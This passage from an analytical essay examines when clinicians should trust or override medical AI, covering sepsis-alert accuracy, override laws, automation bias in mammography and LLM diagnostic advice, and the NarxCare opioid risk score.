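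This is a large difference in a small subgroup, which the researchers chose to examine after the trial had ended, and they call their findings hypothesis-generating. The trial also began later in treatment than Hart's case. Everyone in it had already received at least a litre of fluid, and the participants with advanced kidney disease had received 1.85 litres on average, roughly the guideline's full amount for a person of 60 kilograms. Jorda and colleagues therefore compared ways of continuing after the usual first dose, whereas Hart objected to the first dose itself. The researchers think early fluid appears to help patients with advanced kidney disease too.

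Other studies count against him. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a recent review, reports that many observational studies and trials found no more complications after the standard dose in people with kidney failure or heart failure than in people without them. This may be because sepsis widens the blood vessels, which makes room for extra fluid. But the review also notes that doctors often avoid giving these patients the full dose, so those who received it in the observational studies may have been the ones who looked most able to tolerate it. Yaxley and colleagues found no prospective study designed to answer the question. They call fluid overload a constant danger for dialysis patients, but think the evidence is too limited to recommend early vasopressors, and advise doctors to decide case by case.

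So nobody can say that the fluids would have harmed Hart's patient. A more defensible claim is that nobody should have given them at the routine speed and volume without first considering her kidneys. In the AP's version, the patient received a slow infusion, which fits that advice well. The dopamine is harder to reconcile with the guideline. NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2026 edition puts fluids before vasopressors, and ICU Management & Practice (2026) gives norepinephrine as the first-choice vasopressor. The doctor may have had reasons that neither report of the case mentions.

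Hart could not have known most of this. The CLOVERS reanalysis appeared in July 2024, quite possibly after the event. But he knew that the woman's kidneys could not clear the fluid and that the order had come before anyone had examined her, and he told the charge nurse his reason. He acted responsibly on that evidence, and would have even if a later study had shown that dialysis patients tolerate the full dose.

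### How often a sepsis alert is right

Beebe's case depends much more on the accuracy of the alerts. According to National Nurses United (2024), the largest American nurses' union, the sepsis alerts on her ward came from the records system made by Epic, whose software many American hospitals use. Neither news report about Hart names the program behind his alert.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis and the model missed 1,709 of these (67 per cent), although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Patient Safety Solutions gives the positive predictive value as 12 per cent. Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction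 tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model at different hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Those figures are now mostly out of date. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients, though more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four American health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed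 the first at every site.

To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of septic patients. At Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis, and specificity was 83 per cent. Out of 1,000 encounters, then:

septic and flagged = 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25

not septic but flagged = 959 × 0.17 ≈ 163

positive predictive value = 25 / (25 + 163) ≈ 13 per cent.

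The same arithmetic for all four systems gives:

| Per 1,000 encounters | Septic | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Published positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 20% | 0.92 |

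MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but an alert there is less likely to be right than one in Oregon because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. At Michigan, a flag from the first version multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9 (0.33 divided by 0.17), and a flag from the second multiplies them by about 3.5. The predictive value there seems hardly to have improved since 2021 because the newer study started from a lower rate of sepsis.

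The 13 per cent applies to a patient's whole stay. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and at Michigan sepsis developed within 12 hours after only about 3 per cent of the scores above the threshold. When a nurse sees a single alert, the patient's immediate risk may therefore be much lower than 13 per cent.

Epic also advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Hart's patient had only just arrived. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30 per cent of septic encounters at Michigan. If the Nevada hospital's program had a similar weakness, an alert during the ambulance report deserved less weight than one a few hours later.

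In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the model caught 82 per cent of septic patients at a lower threshold, and 11.4 per cent of its flags were right. The AUROC varied from 0.85 to 0.94 with the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only predictions made before clinicians first ordered a lactate test, which suggests that the model partly picks up clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

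### Programs associated with fewer deaths

A program with many false alarms can still save lives if the people who receive its alerts respond well. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, but other groups have tried to measure them in studies of other programs.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, which monitors more than 150 variables for each emergency patient. When the risk of sepsis is high, it alerts a nurse, who reviews the case with a doctor before they decide on treatment. UC San Diego's *Study* (2024), a press release, reports a 17 per cent fall in mortality across more than 6,000 admissions to two emergency departments. The researchers compared admissions before and after the hospitals switched the program on. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since other changes at about the same time could have contributed.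 Four of the researchers had founded a company to sell such tools.

COMPOSER's designers seem to have anticipated Beebe's complaint. The program sends no alert if another condition explains a patient's signs with higher confidence. The release does not report how well this works for leukaemia. The evidence is stronger for CONCERN, a general warning system, rather than a sepsis alarm, that learns from how nurses document their care. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes a randomised trial at several sites in which the system reduced deaths.

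These results make it hard to defend habitually ignoring alerts. They don't support automatic obedience either, because the hospitals using COMPOSER tested an alert followed by a conversation between a nurse and a doctor.

### How likely is likely enough?

If 87 out of 100 flagged patients do not have sepsis, it may seem obvious that a nurse should be free to disregard a flag. Whether she should do so depends on what the flag would have her do. Let p be the probability that the patient has sepsis, B the benefit of acting if she does, and H the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting is better than not acting when

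p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. When the possible harm is small and the possible benefit is large, a low probability is enough. At 13 per cent, an action is worth taking if its benefit to a septic patient is more than about 6.7 times its harm to a patient without sepsis. The values in this table are invented, but their order is plausible:

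| Action | Harm if not septic (H) | Benefit if septic (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Rapid fluids, healthy kidneys | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Rapid fluids, dialysis patient | 4 | 2 | 67% |

On these numbers, a 13 per cent chance of sepsis easily justifies a blood test, and so does the 3 per cent chance that goes with a single Michigan score. But a 13 per cent chance does not justify rapid fluids, even for someone with healthy kidneys. Somebody should examine the patient first, because a finding such as very low blood pressure might raise the probability well above 17 per cent.

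Suppose that Hart's patient, with her low blood pressure and her catheter, had a 60 per cent chance of sepsis. She should have had the fluids at once if her kidneys were healthy, but not when she was on dialysis. Hart could accept the program's prediction and still refuse, because his objection was about B and H, not p. If rapid fluids would on balance harm a dialysis patient even when she is septic, then B is negative and even a certain prediction of sepsis could not justify giving them. The studies above do not settle whether rapid fluids would cause such harm.

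Beebe's disagreement was about p. The 188 flagged patients at Michigan illustrate how far an experienced nurse's doubt should lower it. If a nurse correctly dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms but also dismissed 20 per cent of the patients with sepsis, she would dismiss about 147 patients without sepsis and 5 with it. A patient she dismissed would therefore have about a 3 per cent chance of sepsis, still above the 2 per cent threshold for a blood test. Her doubt would justify skipping the test only if she dismissed fewer than about one in eight septic patients.

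Beebe may be that good. She told the union's magazine that she had sent patients to intensive care without the alarm going off, and that alerts often flagged people she thought very unlikely to be septic. But nobody has published a count of how often she was right. The negative test is weak evidence of her judgement, because most flagged patients do not have sepsis, and a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would usually have been right too. Her confidence that the patient was not septic may have been reasonable, but it does not follow that drawing his blood was a mistake.

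This calculation leaves out some harms. Blood tests are riskier for someone with a weak immune system, and the harm adds up if the patient is tested each time the alert fires. False alarms also take nurses away from other patients. E. C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told the union's magazine that he could spend nearly an hour following up on them. A hospital that counts only the risk of the blood draw will set its threshold too low.

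### Who is at fault when refusal is risky?

Beebe complied with the alert even though she expected it to be wrong, so she did not trust it blindly or even rely on it. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal, and she described "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

Her patient's record would still look the same as if she had trusted the alert blindly. If the rule was as strict as she believed, she would have drawn the blood whatever signs of error she noticed, so the procedure took no account of evidence that she herself would have considered. Much of the responsibility then shifts to whoever wrote the rule and whoever could grant exceptions.

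The rule may have been sensible for blood tests. If a hospital knows that its nurses sometimes miss sepsis and that testing does little harm, it has good reason to ask for a second opinion before anyone skips a test. The rule is much harder to defend for rapid fluids, because giving them while the nurse looks for a doctor can seriously harm the patient.

Discipline changes the calculation for the nurse but not for the patient. Suppose a hospital punishes a nurse who overrides an alert and misses a case of sepsis, but never one who follows the protocol and harms a patient. If the punishment is as bad for her as a loss of D, her own threshold for acting becomes

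H / (H + B + D).

With D set at 20, the threshold for the dialysis patient in the table drops from 67 per cent to 15 per cent. A nurse who yielded to this pressure would give fluids she thought were more likely to harm than to help.

Beebe and UC Davis disagree about whether she faced any such threat. If the hospital is right, she was freer than she thought and could have phoned a doctor to argue for leaving the patient alone. Her responsibility then depends on what the hospital had told its nurses. Even under the hospital's account, a nurse who skips a sepsis protocol and loses the patient might well expect someone to call her decision blatantly against standards of care.

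Her belief was not unusual. Becker's cites a National Nurses United survey in which 24 per cent of 1,042 registered nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17 per cent could override the algorithm, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent were not allowed to override it. A union that campaigns on the subject may attract respondents with complaints, so the 24 per cent is probably a poor estimate for nurses in general, but the answers show that some nurses believe they cannot refuse.

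Over time, compliance may become blind trust. Clinicians told the Journal that people penalised for overriding an algorithm will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A hospital also learns nothing by treating its nurses' compliance as agreement, because forced agreement fails Goldman's test.

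The charge nurse in Hart's story is the most likely candidate for blind trust. By Hart's account, the charge nurse heard a good reason to reconsider and repeated the order because of the alert. If this was blind trust, it was in the protocol more than in the prediction, since the catheter gave no reason to doubt that the woman was septic. But there may have been a case for speed. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, and a charge nurse has other patients to think about. Hart's account of a single exchange is also too little to show that nothing would have changed the charge nurse's mind. The responsible course was to call a doctor at once, but the doctor stepped in only because the argument was within earshot.

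### Rules on overriding an algorithm

Since 2025, American politicians and unions have tried to give clinicians a right to refuse the output of clinical software. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 9 October 2025. According to LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act*, the bill would bar employers from taking action against health professionals who override the software. Employers would also have to adopt policies that allow timely overrides and let clinicians report how well the software performs. The bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law.

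California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2575, in 2026. According to *AB 2575* (2026), the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, hospitals would have had to tell workers that they could, within their scope of practice, override an output if they judged this appropriate for the patient. According to CalMatters, another clause would have prevented a company or hospital sued by a patient over harm from such software from escaping liability on the ground that a clinician failed to override it. Without a clause of this kind, a nurse in Beebe's position risks blame from her employer if she overrides the software and from its manufacturer if she doesn't.

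Hospitals objected that the bill would protect careless clinicians along with careful ones. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 for a different reason. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide retaliation disputes, and that Newsom thought clinical standards were beyond that office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the clause on lawsuits.

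Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. According to Paubox (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and licensing boards will enforce it. Nonalgorithmic points out that the law leaves the judgement with the clinician but does not settle what happens when exercising that judgement means resisting a system the hospital has bought. Some nurses have sought protection through their contracts instead. In November 2026, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won protections on AI in a new labour contract.

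*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that nurses often have to work with untested tools and get no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

The hospitals' objection has some force against a rule that protects every override a clinician sincerely believes in, since a clinician, like Clifford's shipowner, can be sincere without good grounds. A better rule would protect a nurse who examined the patient, had a reason that bore on the prediction or the treatment, and promptly told a doctor, regardless of how the patient fared. It would exclude a nurse who silenced the alarm without reading it. Someone would have to decide which overrides qualify, and a nursing board could do so more credibly than a labour office.

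By his own account, Hart would qualify under such a rule, even if his patient had later died of sepsis. Beebe would have been free to skip the blood test once she had told a doctor her reason. But if the doctor had listened to her and still asked for the test, that decision would seem reasonable given the probabilities.

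## Mammograms read with wrong suggestions

Hart and Beebe both knew they disagreed with the software. A radiologist who sees a program's opinion along with the scan may never notice a disagreement, because the opinion can affect what she thinks the scan shows. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Much of the medical evidence comes from mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast.

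In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. Each was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

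The 11 least experienced readers had been reading mammograms for five months on average. They chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the five most experienced, who averaged nearly 11 years, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

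These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did because, as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports, the researchers did not compare the results with unaided reading. If a novice would have scored 60 per cent alone, correct suggestions would have added about 20 points and wrong ones taken away about 40, so a third of the 60-point gap would have come from correct suggestions helping. The readers also knew that no patient's care depended on their answers, and Sánchez notes that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use.

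### A screening trial in which AI helped

The largest trial of AI in breast screening had a much better result. In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

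Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, and that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI support was not much worse on this measure.

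The gain in sensitivity needs careful reading too. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which is roughly

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80 per cent with AI support, and

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74 per cent without it,

where the figures are cancers per 1,000 women found at screening and between screenings. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would have stayed harmless.

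### How both results can hold

MASAI compared whole ways of running a screening service, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when a suggestion is wrong. If q is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then

average accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy with correct suggestions + q × accuracy with wrong suggestions.

For the least experienced readers at q = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62 per cent. At q = 0.05 it is about 77 per cent.

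Whether the suggestions help on average depends on how well the readers would do alone. If accuracy is c with correct suggestions, w with wrong ones and u without any, the suggestions help when

q < (c − u) / (c − w).

Nobody measured u in this experiment, so the last column of the table assumes that every group would have scored 75 per cent unaided.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Average, 30% wrong | Average, 5% wrong | Suggestions help if fewer than this share are wrong |
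|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% | 8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% | 11% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% | 20% |

On that assumption, a program that is wrong 5 per cent of the time improves every group's average, and one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time lowers it. So AI support can improve a screening service even though radiologists often follow it when it is wrong.

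The calculation assumes that readers respond to wrong suggestions the same way however rare those suggestions are, which is doubtful. A reader whose program errs in one case out of 20 has better reason to go along with it than a reader whose program errs in six, and she gets less practice at catching mistakes. Her accuracy on the wrong suggestions could then be even lower than in the experiment.

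An error rate near 5 per cent is realistic for some programs, but the overall rate can be misleading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 British mammograms and counted any cancer that appeared within 39 months. Specificity was 94.3 per cent and sensitivity 54.1 per cent. The detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, of which the program missed about 8. It also raised about 56 false alarms per 1,000 women. It was therefore wrong for roughly 6 per cent of all women, but for 46 per cent of those with cancer. The first human reader had a lower sensitivity, 43.7 per cent, and many of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible.

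### When the program misses a cancer

Later experiments included an unaided reading, which the study by Dratsch and colleagues lacked. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial program. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze settled on these pictures slightly less often than before.

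The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy breast that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they worked alone. Only two did so when the program gave it suspicion scores of 10 to 35 per cent. The low scores may have reassured them. A reader can also inspect a visible mark and reject it, which she can't do when the program marks nothing.

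The study was small, the readers always worked unaided first, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the program was wrong on 28 of the 60. But the result is compatible with MASAI's. Suppose a program correctly marks 80 of 100 cancers. If readers find 39 per cent instead of 71 per cent of the other 20, they miss about six more. They still find more cancers overall if the program's marks help them find more than six extra among the 80.

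False alarms mislead some people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3 per cent of readings, down from 63.3 per cent without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 63.3 per cent of readings both with and without AI.

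It is also unclear how much of the bias is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than from a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent against 85.0), because at its chosen threshold the AI was less specific than a human first reader.

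### Do explanations help?

A radiologist who could see why a program had reached its answer might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Clinicians at hospitals in 13 states saw a series of AI predictions with or without explanations, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

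An ordinary model shown with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by the 11.3 points mentioned earlier, and image-based explanations did not reliably reverse the loss. The explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. The clinicians therefore had a defeater for the model's predictions but mostly failed to use it.

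A more recent experiment had the opposite result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the program's BI-RADS suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw a shifted suggestion before making their decision, it misled them in 36.1 per cent of cases, but only 17.8 per cent when they also had a heat map.

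There are reasons to be cautious about this improvement. The heat maps came in the last of three rounds, when the radiologists had already seen the same pictures twice. The researchers also made the errors by altering the model's answers, which may matter even more. If the heat maps came from the original model, they would have fitted its original answer and clashed with the altered one, giving readers a clue. When a model makes its own mistake, the heat map comes from the same faulty calculation, as it did in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Dratsch and colleagues' interface could also display a heat map, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but the wrong suggestions still misled the readers.

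Explanations that give the doctor something to compare, such as similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis, look more promising. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that these methods had the most consistent benefits, though some of the studies had only 10 or 16 participants.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A language model can give a long explanation for its answer, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The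 radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the bare answer. With the list of five, they adopted a wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases against 75), which may explain part of the benefit.

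Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to protect them fully from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received language-model advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half its cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group whose advice was unaltered. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

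Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a large effect of specialist training. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast cases, each with an estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior residents' correct management decisions fell from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent. Those of senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, fell only from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. The residents also rated their confidence in the estimates from 1 to 5. The seniors' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones. The juniors' medians were 4 and 3, so they seem to have had some doubt about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

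A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion is not always biased by it, because the doctor may have made the same mistake unprompted. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an assistant generated diagnoses in all of them but displayed them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant visible, compared with 62.3 per cent with it hidden. One of the researchers works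 for the company that makes the assistant.

Several of these experiments used versions of GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which lowers q in the formula above, but this does not show that doctors have become better at catching the remaining mistakes.

### Losing the skill to notice

A doctor can catch a program's error only if she can still do some of the work herself. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

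The fall might reflect a loss of skill, or doctors may have paid less attention when the program was off. Differences in the patients or the season could also explain part of it, since nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI. Sánchez found no other study that had measured such a loss directly, and treats the Polish result as an early signal. There is also good evidence that AI helps while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

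If the loss is real, a doctor may be right to rely on the program at every examination and yet become steadily less able to notice its errors. Judging each decision separately would miss this problem. The doctor would also be unlikely to notice the change herself, because she has no count of the adenomas she misses. Her hospital can track it by having her work unaided from time to time, and Sánchez suggests studying such checks as a safety measure.

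### Can an unnoticed bias be a fault?

Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts, a radiologist whose reading has shifted towards a wrong suggestion may have none. She looks at the mammogram, sees what seems to be a suspicious shape and honestly reports it. One could conclude that automation bias is a misfortune, like poor eyesight, and never a failure of epistemic responsibility.

This is plausible for a single reading but not for the radiologist's working habits. Someone with poor eyesight is not to blame for failing to see a road sign, but he may be to blame for driving without glasses. A radiologist can't decide to be uninfluenced, but she can write down her own reading before she opens the program's, or review past disagreements to see which reading was correct. How much she should do depends on what she could know. The experiments are now well enough known that a specialist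 who uses such a program every day has little excuse for never having considered the problem.

Radiologists who read a mammogram before seeing the program's suggestion can still be misled by it. In the Milan study, they changed their answer to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9 per cent of cases, almost as often as they followed wrong suggestions they saw first (36.1 per cent). But answering first does leave a record of the radiologist's own opinion, which a colleague can compare with the program's.

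Readers are sometimes aware of the influence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* collected residents' reasons for revising a reading after they saw an AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and finds a shadow she missed has new evidence from the image itself. If she knows she changed her answer only because she trusted the AI, she can at least ask whether it is reliable for this kind of image.

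Deferring to the system was a reasonable policy for the least experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who had five months' experience, even though it led them to the wrong category in four out of five cases where it erred. They rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The system had also been right on all of the first ten mammograms. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only about once in 35 attempts (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The readers may not have known for certain that all ten suggestions were correct, but they had no reason to expect that almost a third of the rest would be wrong.

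The experienced readers have less of an excuse, because they were better able to recognise evidence in the image against the suggestion. But as a group they did not trust the system blindly, since they still chose the right category for nearly half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging, worry that once radiologists have learned to trust such a system, they could "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them". A radiologist who did this would be trusting blindly, even if each step towards it had seemed reasonable.

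General warnings are unlikely to prevent this. Hanhart and Zohar cite a decade of research in which teaching doctors about cognitive biases did not consistently improve their accuracy. They recommend teaching doctors where a particular program tends to fail and where their own recognition does. A radiologist who knows that a program often misses a certain kind of tumour can look for it herself, but if she is told only to "beware of automation bias", she doesn't know what to look for. If the hospital or the manufacturer knows of such a weakness and doesn't tell her, it bears much of the blame for a missed tumour.

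Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, divides responsibility similarly. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee them must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They are also expected to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

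Awareness is a modest demand, since 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the 44 physicians. The rest of Article 14 may do more for patients if regulators interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that doctors using a program catch its errors. The article does not yet bind the makers of mammography software. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

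## An opioid risk score and a patient who says she is in pain

A radiologist who doubts a program's suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but pain often has no visible sign to check. A doctor who doubts a program's warning about a patient in pain has to rely largely on what the patient says. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired on a woman named Kathryn, whose doctors received such a warning about her and stopped treating her.

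Kathryn has endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. Opioid painkillers mostly controlled her severe abdominal pain. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, recounts that when she went to hospital because of the pain, staff gave her opioids but sent her home a couple of days later, still unwell. The only hint of a reason was a remark about "how high some risk scores are in your chart", made in July 2020 according to Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*. Her gynaecologist then stopped seeing her, and pharmacies turned her away.

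The scores came from NarxCare, a program that summarises a patient's prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Kathryn later found a likely cause. Her sick pets had needed strong medicines, and the program had apparently counted their prescriptions as hers. She could not find a way to clear her record, and she kept looking without success for a doctor who would prescribe what she needed.

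This is Kathryn's account, and her doctors may have had reasons they did not give her. Nobody has published her scores with and without the pets' drugs, but her explanation is credible given how the program works.

### How NarxCare turns prescriptions into a number

American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, which are databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), uses these records to calculate two kinds of score. Separate Narx Scores measure a patient's exposure to opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The Overdose Risk Score compares the patient's record with those of people who died of an unintentional overdose.

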